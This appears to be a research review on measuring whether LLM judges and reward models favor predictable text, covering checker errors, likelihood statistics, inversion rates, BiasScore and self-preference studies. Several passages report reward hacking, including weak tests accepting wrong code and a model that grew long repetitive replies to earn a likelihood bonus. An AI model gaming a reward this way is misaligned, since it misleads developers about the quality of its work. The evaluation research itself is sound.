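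Another problem with answers written by people or by another model is that they may be improbable for the generator only because of their style. One solution is to give the generator an outline of the unusual approach and have it write the answer itself. This is practical, since three models that Hadhoud and colleagues tested wrote programs from other models' explanations at least as successfully as from their own. The tester should remove the outline from the prompt before measuring likelihood, because the outline makes the answer much more probable.

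Factual answers can't be checked by running them, so each question needs a source that the tester can cite, and a date if the answer could change. The largest pyramid in the world by volume, for example, is the Great Pyramid of Cholula in Mexico, but a model asked which country has the largest pyramid may well give "Egypt" a higher probability than "Mexico". The question has to say "by volume", because the tallest pyramid is in Egypt. Such answers are short, so length is easy to match, but the tester should add up the probabilities of the different ways to say "Mexico" before calling it improbable.

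### Errors in the labels

Everything so far assumes that the checker is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the checkers that developers use to reward language models during training. It found that whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs, often accept wrong programs, although tests written by a language model tend to reject correct ones. Language models used as checkers tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on a set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

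In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how much rule-based checkers depend on formatting. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, though Xin scored each one only on the forms it was meant to handle, so the rates aren't based on exactly the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library, Math-Verify, disagreed about half the time.

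With Math-Verify's default settings, 93.0% of the failures involved trivial changes to spaces, line breaks or punctuation. For example, it accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. Another checker gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and was right about the rest. A tester who counted a crash as a rejection would therefore have mislabeled many correct answers. That checker also accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed an error of one part in ten thousand.

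Xin's percentages don't give the share of ordinary answers that these checkers get wrong, because models don't write every kind of rewrite equally often. But in another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of about 226,000 real responses that a checker had rejected were correct. If a tester took "fluent wrong answers" from such a set, more than a third of them might be right. An evaluator that scored those correct answers highly would look biased when it was correcting the checker's mistakes.

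Weak unit tests can accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 code changes that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A language model judged 6.9% of them wrong.

Accepting wrong answers as correct does the most damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers to a hard problem are correct, and the tests accept all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones will pass. About half of the answers that pass are therefore wrong, and an evaluator should give those low scores. If the generator were right half the time, only about 1% of the answers that passed the same tests would be wrong. A tester looking for rare successes therefore needs much stricter tests than one estimating a model's overall accuracy.

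Adding more tests helps only if the tests are valid. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 1.18 million automatically generated tests for contest problems and found that only 67.1% obeyed the problems' input rules. Of the 10,166 problems they studied, more than 4,000 had tests that rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. One cause was invalid inputs, and another was that many problems have more than one correct output but the tests accepted only one. For example, if the task is to order n jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, there can be up to n! valid orders, and a checker that compares the output with a single stored order will reject all but that one.

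*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that multiplying the number of tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected to 89.35%, but did not keep the share of correct programs accepted high. *AetherCode* (2025) sets a sensible standard: its tests accept every correct program in its collection and reject every wrong one. For this purpose, the collection should include some strange but correct programs, since tests that accept all ordinary solutions could still reject an unusual one.

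Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but the formal statement being proved may not match the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The totals count some problems more than once, because several collections are copies or revisions of others.

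Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other statements leave out part of the problem, such as a request to find when two sides of an inequality are equal. In one problem from an earlier version of the CombiBench collection, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

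A proof that Lean accepts might be unusual because it exploits a mistake in the formal statement. An evaluator that reads the original problem in English would be right to reject it. Before using an unusual proof, the tester should check that the formal statement matches the English one and that its assumptions can all be true at once.

### When the checker rejects unusual answers too

Rare correct answers are more likely than common ones to take a form that the checker's author didn't expect, so an exact checker can reject them more often. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of 1,200 verdicts in which a checker wrongly rejected six correct surfaces because they were built from a different mesh of small pieces than the reference.

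The problem is much more common in software engineering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 bug-fixing tasks that one of its models hadn't solved consistently. Experienced engineers found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that required particular implementation details. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark were broken, some because the tests were too strict and others because the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

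If a checker rejects answers in unexpected formats, a plot of its rejections against likelihood could look like a bias toward predictable text. Testers can distinguish the two by reformatting the answers. The checker will reject even a common answer in an unexpected format and pass a rare one in the expected format, but an evaluator biased against improbable content should still underrate the rare answer after reformatting.

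Learned evaluators can also be sensitive to format. In the math problems that Wu and colleagues used, the correct answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always followed an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A test that kept this difference could have measured a preference for boxed answers rather than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate when developers use a checker for training, and the same is true here. Random label errors would make a real effect harder to see. Errors that fall mostly on unusual answers could create a false effect or hide a real one, and collecting more items wouldn't help.

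### Damaged text and missing candidates

One shortcut is to sample at a high temperature, which makes a language model choose improbable tokens more often. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. If every step of a 200-token answer offered the same choice, the least likely token would appear about 15 times on average instead of twice.

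Those 15 tokens are scattered through the answer, and few will contribute to a new idea. They are more likely to produce odd words, wrong variable names or digressions. Most of the resulting answers will be wrong, and those that pass the check may be rare mainly because of these flaws. An evaluator that scores them below clean text may only be responding to the flaws. Drawing more samples at an ordinary temperature takes more compute but avoids most of this problem. Even then, the least likely correct sample may only be rare because it has a typo, so it is better to group the samples by approach and choose a clean example of a rare approach.

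Another shortcut is to have an LLM judge or reward model screen out bad candidates, but this also removes the answers that the test most needs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model checking answers without a reference rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. They also report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for math, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

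The missing answers wouldn't be random. If the evaluator under test makes the same mistakes as the screening model, the screening will have removed many of the answers the evaluator would have underrated, and the evaluator may appear unbiased. A panel of judges only partly solves this, because judges' mistakes tend to overlap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

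Screening for readability is still worthwhile, but people can do it without seeing any evaluator's scores, and they should hold wrong answers to the same standard. If the tester also records how many candidates each step removed and how probable those candidates were, readers can see whether the process removed the rarest correct answers.

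## Measuring how far scores follow likelihood

For each verified answer, a tester needs its likelihood and the evaluator's score. If a generator's common answers are right more often than its rare ones, an accurate evaluator will also score the common ones higher, and the tester will mistake this for bias unless the measure accounts for correctness.

### Whose probabilities to use

The generator's probabilities show which correct answers are rare in practice, but the evaluator's own probabilities are better for explaining a low score, and the two can differ considerably. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges from four model families compare answers written by models from the same four families. Under the judge, answers from its own family had an average log probability of −0.69 per token (a typical token probability of about 0.50), compared with −1.38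 (about 0.25) for answers from other families. They used only the first 400 characters of each answer, which is enough to measure familiarity but could miss an unusual step later. For a reward model, the tester has to use the base model's probabilities.

Another option is to measure likelihood with a third model that neither wrote nor judged the answers. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) uses perplexities from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compare personal narratives with rewrites by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a single model puts every text on the same scale, but an answer that is improbable under GPT-2 may be likely under a much larger model. A third model's perplexities therefore can't establish that an answer was improbable for the model that wrote it.

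### Length, prompts and hidden probabilities

Total log probability favors short answers. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.8, the total is −22.3. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 totals −13.9, which is higher even though each token is less predictable. The per-token averages, −0.22 and −0.69, correctly rank the longer answer as more predictable.

Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of length. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found that 200-token human-written passages averaged −3.46 per token under GPT-2, while 10-token ones averaged −5.48. This is probably because the model has little context for predicting the first few words of a passage. Short passages also varied much more. Based on the normal curves Janga and Zhan fitted, a tester who called anything below −4 improbable would give that label to about 86% of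 the 10-token passages and 10% of the 200-token ones. The difference is probably smaller for answers to questions, because the prompt gives the model some context, but it is still safer to compare answers of similar length.

The likelihood should also be the probability of the answer given the prompt. "Mexico" is an improbable way to begin a text, but the relevant probability is the one it has after the question about pyramids. It isn't always obvious what to count as the prompt. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests that included a constraint, such as using exactly five numbers. They measured the likelihood of each reply given the request without the constraint. One model had replied with little more than a string of digits, which is likely as a reply to the constraint but unlikely as a reply to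 the question.

Yoon and colleagues also left out the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and scored only the final answer. This matters for rare solutions because a page of reasoning that leads to Saidak's proof would make the proof look common, as an outline in the prompt would.

Sampling settings can also cause errors. Developers often sample at a low temperature or exclude the least likely tokens, and using the resulting probabilities would make rare answers look even rarer, or impossible. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) avoids this by generating answers with whatever settings work well but always computing likelihoods at a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded.

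Probabilities aren't available for many closed models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve judges, but its perplexity analysis includes only the nine with open weights. A common workaround is to use another model's probabilities. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), for example, compares GPT-4's ratings with perplexities from GPT-3. Random errors in the substitute usually make scores look less dependent on likelihood than they are. Systematic errors could make them look less or more dependent, for example if the substitute comes from the same family as the model that wrote half the answers. Repeating the analysis with several substitutes is a partial check for these errors.

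The alternative is to sample the closed model many times and count how often each approach appears. If an approach never appears in 1,000 samples, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.3%, since 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. This takes more computation than one pass through an open model, but it measures the closed model directly.

### A perfect evaluator with a correlation of 0.6

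Suppose a tester collects 100 answers, half of them common and half rare.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | 40 | 10 |
| **Rare** | 10 | 40 |

A perfect evaluator gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. The correlation between its scores and whether an answer is common is

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = \frac{1500}{2500} = 0.6$$

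This evaluator has no bias, although a correlation of 0.6 could be mistaken for strong evidence of it. The 40 common correct answers and the 10 rare correct ones all get 1, and every wrong answer gets 0, so commonness makes no difference to the score once correctness is fixed. The correlation comes entirely from the generator, which is right more often when it gives a common answer.

Differences between prompts can cause the same problem. Easy questions tend to get predictable answers that are mostly right, so scores and likelihoods may rise together across questions even if they are unrelated among answers to the same question. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* reports that AI judges rated summaries lower as the articles being summarized became less predictable, although human experts didn't. Pooling all the summaries would mix this effect of the articles' predictability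 with any effect of the summaries' own predictability. The simplest remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the likelihoods before comparing them.

### Measures that hold correctness fixed

After that subtraction, the tester can calculate two correlations between score s and log-likelihood per token ℓ, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{corr}(s, \ell \mid \text{correct}), \qquad r_{\text{wrong}} = \text{corr}(s, \ell \mid \text{wrong})$$

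The correlation between score and likelihood is better evidence among correct answers than among wrong ones, because wrong answers differ in how wrong they are, and a garbled one may deserve a lower score than a near miss. If an evaluator outputs only 0 or 1 and judges every answer correctly, its scores don't vary within either group. Both correlations are then undefined, so the tester should compare average scores instead.

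*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) holds correctness fixed for a judge choosing between answers in different languages. The correct answer was always in one language and the wrong answer in another, and the judge's preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4. But the judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity. Fixing correctness therefore isn't enough to isolate the effect of likelihood if another feature, such as language or length, also varies with it.

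A correlation doesn't show whether wrong answers actually win. The inversion rate does. For N problems, each with a rare correct answer and a fluent wrong one,

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s(\text{fluent wrong}_i) \ge s(\text{rare correct}_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. This rate needs a baseline, because even an unbiased evaluator makes mistakes. The tester can get one by replacing the rare correct answer with the usual correct answer and keeping the same wrong answer. If 30 of 100 rare answers lose but only 12 of the usual ones do, the excess is 18 percentage points.

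The order in which two answers are shown also affects which one an LLM judge picks. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. If a tester recorded each of those cases as a tie and counted ties as inversions, the inversion rate would be at least 55% regardless of which answers were right. It is better to test both orders and report ties separately.

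A regression uses all the answers at once and can control for length. For answer j to problem i, the model is

$$s_{ij} = a_i + b\,c_{ij} + g\,\ell_{ij} + d\,\log T_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here a is a baseline for each problem, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient b is the reward for being correct, and g is the likelihood dependence.

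Suppose an evaluator's score is exactly the correctness label (1 or 0) plus 0.6 times the log-likelihood per token, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). A correct answer at −2.4 scores 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and a wrong answer at −0.5 scores 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the wrong answer scores higher. If b is the weight on correctness and g is the weight on log-likelihood per token, the two answers tie when the gap between their log-likelihoods per token is b/g. Here the tie is at 1/0.6, or about 1.67 nats, and the actual gap is 1.9. At a gap of 1.67 nats, the typical token in the wrong answer is about 5.3 times as probable as the typical token in the correct one.

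Multiplying all of an evaluator's scores by 10 doesn't change b/g, so testers can use the ratio to compare reward models with different scales. They can also use it to judge whether an evaluator depends on likelihood enough to prefer wrong answers. If b/g were 0.1, an inversion would need a gap of 10 nats per token, which readable answers to the same question will hardly ever have, so the evaluator would almost never prefer a wrong answer because of likelihood, even though its scores depend on it.

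The regression works best when correctness and likelihood are unrelated in the test set. In the 100-answer example, their correlation of 0.6 raises the variance of the estimate of g by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56. The tester would need 56% more answers to get the same precision as with 25 answers in each cell. The natural mix also has few of the answers that matter, with only 10 rare correct ones and 10 common wrong ones.

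Awuni and colleagues used a similar regression to study why judges favored answers from their own family. After controlling for quality, length and several other features, they found that the log-odds of support were 0.299 higher for answers from the judge's family. Adding the likelihood difference to the regression reduced this to 0.116, a fall of 61%. The judge could be responding to some feature of style that also makes text predictable, so they don't claim that likelihood causes 61% of the effect.

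### Why the test needs labels

The regression depends on having correctness labels from outside the evaluator. It might seem possible to do without them by collecting enough comparisons from a judge and estimating both the quality of each answer and the judge's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this can't work for any fixed feature of the answers. Let θ be an answer's unknown quality, x the feature and k the judge's bias toward it. The judge's choices depend only on differences in θ + kx, and for any number δ,

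$$(\theta + \delta x) + (k - \delta)x = \theta + kx$$

so a judge with less bias and answers of different quality would make exactly the same choices.

In the example above, the wrong answer scores 0.14 higher than the correct one. One explanation is that the judge is unbiased and the wrong answer is better by 0.14. Another is that the wrong answer is worse by 1 but gets a bonus of 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 for being predictable. We can tell these explanations apart with a label marking which answer is wrong, but not with more comparisons.

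Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges, using empty elaboration as the feature instead of likelihood. Across 48 sets of comparisons, changing the assumed bias did not change how well the model fit, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. They then wrote terse and elaborate versions of the same content and treated the two as equal in quality. With this design, the data did constrain the estimate of the bias, and more tightly in larger sets.

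The same design works for likelihood if the tester rewords a correct answer without making it less clear. This usefully supplements correctness labels, which don't account for differences in clarity. If clearer answers are also more predictable, trying to remove a supposed bias toward predictable answers could make an evaluator worse. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, longer summaries tended to get higher human ratings, and correcting for length reduced recovery of the best summaries from 52% to 43%.

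### BiasScore

In February 2024, Ohi and colleagues proposed an early measure of likelihood bias, BiasScore, which uses human ratings instead of correctness labels. For each text, they calculate two numbers:

$$\text{LS} = \log P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}), \qquad \text{US} = \text{Score}_{\text{model}} - \text{Score}_{\text{human}}$$

BiasScore is the Spearman correlation, computed on ranks, between the likelihood score (LS) and the unfairness score (US). US is positive when the judge rates a text higher than people do, after rescaling so that both sets of ratings have the same mean and range. BiasScore runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value indicates likelihood bias.

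They tried it on two tasks whose outputs people had already rated: turning structured data into English sentences (2,846 examples) and correcting grammar (4,221 examples). The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each with eight rated examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 didn't provide the necessary probabilities, so they used Llama 2's likelihoods for both judges.

To reduce the bias, they then changed the eight examples in the prompt. They rescaled LS and US to a common range and picked the training examples with the largest |LS + US|, which are likely texts that the judge had overrated and unlikely texts that it had underrated. They included the human ratings with these examples. The table gives BiasScore with random and selected examples.

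| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5, random | GPT-3.5, selected | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text, overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data to text, relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data to text, fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Grammar correction, overall | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Both judges showed the bias on every criterion. For data to text, the selected examples reduced their overall bias, though the reductions were only marginally significant. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings also rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The overall changes in grammar correction were smaller and not significant. In one case, Llama 2 had given 2.46 out of 5 to "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", a sentence that people rated 85 out of 100 and that ranked 541st of 568 in likelihood. With the selected examples, Llama 2 rated it 4.32.

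GPT-3.5 had the higher BiasScores even though the likelihoods came from Llama 2. This suggests the scores reflect something more general than each judge's own probabilities. Length is one possibility, because Ohi and colleagues define LS as a total, not an average per token. A judge that marked long sentences down more than people do would have a positive BiasScore even if predictability had no effect.

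BiasScore has two other limitations. If the human raters share the judge's taste for familiar text, the subtraction removes it. The values are also hard to interpret without knowing how often likely answers are right. Here is what three imaginary evaluators would get on the 100 answers above, with the correctness labels standing in for human ratings:

| Evaluator | Correlation with commonness | Wrong answer wins | Tie | BiasScore |
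|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | No gaps to correlate |
| Gives 1 to common answers, 0 to rare ones | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Gives 0 or 1 at random | 0 | 25% | 50% | −0.42 |

The middle columns compare common wrong answers with rare correct ones. The second evaluator's scores depend only on how common an answer is, yet its BiasScore is only 0.45, because it agrees with the labels on 80 of the 100 answers. A value of 0.38 could therefore indicate a severe bias. The random evaluator underrates the common answers, which are mostly right, and overrates the rare ones, so it gets −0.42, as though it were biased against common answers. Ohi and colleagues illustrate a random evaluator with a BiasScore of zero, but this happens only if human ratings are unrelated to likelihood.

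*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) sorts pairs of answers into bins by their difference in perplexity, then plots how often the judge and the human raters choose the first answer in each bin. This shows whether the gap between the judge and people grows steadily with the difference in perplexity or appears only when that difference is large, which a single correlation can't show. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge favors a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same quantity for six unrelated judges. This isolates the bias peculiar to one judge, but it would be a poor way to measure bias toward likely answers, because it would also subtract any bias that all the judges share.

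### Checking that the evaluator can do the task

The random evaluator is a reason to check competence before measuring bias. As in the sorting example, the usual correct answers can serve as controls, paired with the main test's fluent wrong answers. An evaluator that measured only likelihood could fail this check, so a failure doesn't show that an evaluator is unbiased. It means the items are too hard to measure that evaluator's bias.

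Raw agreement with the labels is a poor way to measure competence. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and point out that it takes no account of chance. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

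Here both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are 0.8, so kappa is 0.

Weak judges can produce large false effects. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reexamined studies in which judges had chosen their own wrong answers over better ones. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the substitute. On one set of chat questions, Llama 3.1 8B had chosen its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose the substitutes. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. The excess inversion rate likewise compares the judge's mistakes on rare answers with its mistakes on the usual ones.

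Dropping the individual problems on which an evaluator fails the check doesn't solve this. An evaluator that guesses will pass the check on about half the problems and then prefer the wrong answer on about half of those, which could look like a strong bias in a competent evaluator. Requiring it to pass five different control pairs for each problem would reduce the lucky passes to about 3%. It is simpler to judge competence over the whole set and leave out evaluators that perform near chance. Xu and colleagues excluded one judge that found only 12% of the best items, when picking at random would have found about 17%.

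Keeping judges that hardly distinguish between items can also hide an effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that two of its ten judges were like this, but that their near-zero gaps still counted as evidence about self-preference in a model with a single effect for all judges.

### Counting prompts instead of answers

Twenty answers to one question are not twenty independent tests. They share a topic and a level of difficulty, and an evaluator that misunderstands the question may misjudge all of them. For an average such as the inversion rate, with m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same prompt, the effective number of observations is

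$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 prompts, 20 pairs per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. The correct confidence interval is about 2.6 times as wide as one that treats the pairs as independent.

A bootstrap over prompts handles this without an estimate of ρ. The tester draws 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every answer to each one, and recalculates the measure. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Awuni and colleagues used this method for their main estimate, with 2,000 repetitions, because their 9,312 judgments came from only 194 prompts.

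Adding prompts usually helps more than adding answers. With very few independent units, statistical significance may be impossible to reach. Xu and colleagues had only three to five sets of items for some judges, and their test flips the signs of the sets' results in every possible combination. Five sets give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the effect.

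A claim about judges in general must also account for variation between judges, because ten judges tested on the same prompts are a sample of only ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* lets the size of the effect differ from judge to judge. The estimates stayed the same, but once the standard errors included the variation between judges, no criterion showed a significant average self-preference. A tester could also let the likelihood coefficient g vary by judge.

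### Controls with a known answer

If a test finds no likelihood dependence, the evaluator may be unbiased or the test may be too weak. A positive control, an evaluator whose scores are known to depend on likelihood, helps distinguish these cases. The simplest way to make one is to add a known multiple of the log-likelihood, plus some noise, to the correctness labels. If the multiple is 0.6, the regression should recover a g of about 0.6. Repeating this with smaller multiples shows the weakest dependence the test can detect.

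Some developers already train models with rewards that are probabilities by construction. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), has a model write out its reasoning z for a question x, then replaces the model's final answer with the known correct answer y*. The reward is

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

which is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after that reasoning. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average of the token probabilities instead of their product. If the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.55.

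The probability of the reference answer sets these rewards, so a tester who uses them as controls has to vary that answer. The tester can keep the reasoning fixed, substitute an equally correct but less common wording of the reference, and calculate exactly how far the reward should fall. VeriFree's reward should usually depend more strongly on the reference's probability than the average that Yu and colleagues use.

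Yu and colleagues also subtract the reward the reference answer would get with no reasoning, which gives the tester a third, weaker control. Suppose a common wording scores 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.6 without it, while a rare wording scores 0.4 and 0.1. The raw rewards differ by 0.5, but after the subtraction both are 0.3. A good measure should show that the raw rewards depend heavily on likelihood and that the subtracted rewards don't.

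These rewards can be accurate. When people labeled responses to general questions as right or wrong, a rule-based checker ranked a correct response above a wrong one 61% of the time, counting ties as half, and a trained verifier did so 69% of the time. Yu and colleagues' probability reward, which has the advantage of starting from a known correct answer, did better than both. An evaluator can therefore depend on likelihood by design and still be useful, so testers need to measure dependence and accuracy separately.

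Rewarding the likelihood of the model's own response is riskier. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy constraints that a program could check, with a bonus of up to 0.1 for likely text. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the quality of the responses, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and became very repetitive. Repetition easily raises the average per token, because text that has already appeared several times is highly predictable. If a single response grew by that much and its first 485 tokens still averaged −1.50, the rest would need to average about −0.35 for the whole response to average −0.68.

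Training without the bonus also lowered quality, to 2.16, but it produced very unlikely responses, with log-likelihood falling to −5.91. Yoon and colleagues kept quality at 4.01 by giving a fixed bonus only within a range of likelihoods set by the original model's responses with and without the constraint. Quality was therefore low at both high and low likelihoods. A straight-line regression would describe this pattern badly, so a tester should plot scores against likelihood before relying on a single coefficient. The repetitive responses would also make good test items because they are probable but poor.

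An exact checker serves as the negative control, so its inversion rate and likelihood coefficient should both be zero. If the same checker supplied the correctness labels, both values will be zero automatically, and the control only shows that the analysis contains no arithmetic mistakes. A second checker, with different tests or a different way of comparing answers, is more informative. If its verdicts appear to depend on likelihood, one of the two checkers is probably making mistakes that are more common on rare answers, and the tester should fix those before drawing conclusions about any learned evaluator.

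## Do judges and reward models score predictable text higher?

Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers take answers that models have already written, measure how predictable each one is, and check whether scores rise with predictability. LLM judges often favor predictable text, sometimes more than people do. The effect looks modest in studies that control for other differences between answers, and no observational study shows that it makes a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one.

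### Judges compared with people

The idea that judges favor their own writing because they find it predictable comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Wataoka and colleagues published in October 2024. Ohi and colleagues' BiasScore had suggested something similar eight months earlier. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared replies from two models. Eight of the models in the collection then judged the same pairs in both orders.

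GPT-4 had the largest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

That gap of 0.52 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect judge could have one almost as large. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90% of pairs, and people vote for the worse reply 10% of the time. Half of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, so a perfect judge would agree with only 50% of them, compared with 99% of the votes for GPT-4, a gap of 0.49.

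Wataoka and colleagues then compared judges' preferences with people's at each size of perplexity gap between the two replies. Four of the six models whose perplexities they could calculate favored the more predictable reply more strongly than people did: two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an Open Assistant model. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, did not. For the four that did, it made little difference whether the judge had written either reply. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

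Perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, so this explanation is untested for it. Voters' mistakes can also make an accurate judge look biased toward predictable text. If the more predictable reply is better in 80% of some group of pairs, a perfect judge will choose it 80% of the time, but voters who err 10% of the time will choose it 74% of the time. The disagreements that Wataoka and colleagues examined were mostly about style, not facts. When asked to list blue items, for example, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

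### Judges and their model families

Awuni and colleagues avoided direct self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. The prompts came from three collections of mostly open-ended requests.

Their first result is that a judge's bias toward its own model family should be measured against other judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, counting a tie as half a win, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the Qwen judge's 62.0% with the average of 46.0% it gave other families' answers would put the bias at 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%, which is also a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge's own scores would show no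 bias toward Yi, because it gave other families' answers 50.1%.

Measured this way, all four families favored their own outputs, by 6.7 points on average (95% interval: 5.3 to 8.4). Quality differences that people could see didn't explain the effect. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdicts to the regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

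Likelihood accounted for much more of it. Adding the judge's own log-likelihoods cut the coefficient by 61%, as the previous section described. In the same regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's likelihood advantage was associated with a 0.144 increase in its log-odds of support. If two answers were otherwise even, an advantage of that size would give the more predictable one about a 53.6% chance of support instead of 50%.

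This is the best estimate of likelihood dependence in a modern judge, but the control for quality is weak. The regression with likelihoods left out the human verdicts and measured quality with one rating per model family, which can't show that one Qwen answer is better than another. The likelihood coefficient may therefore include the judge's response to clarity.

### When the judge may know the answer

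*Fairness or Fluency?* uses 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. Each judge chooses between the correct option and one wrong option. In the comparisons relevant here, one option is in English and the other may be in another language.

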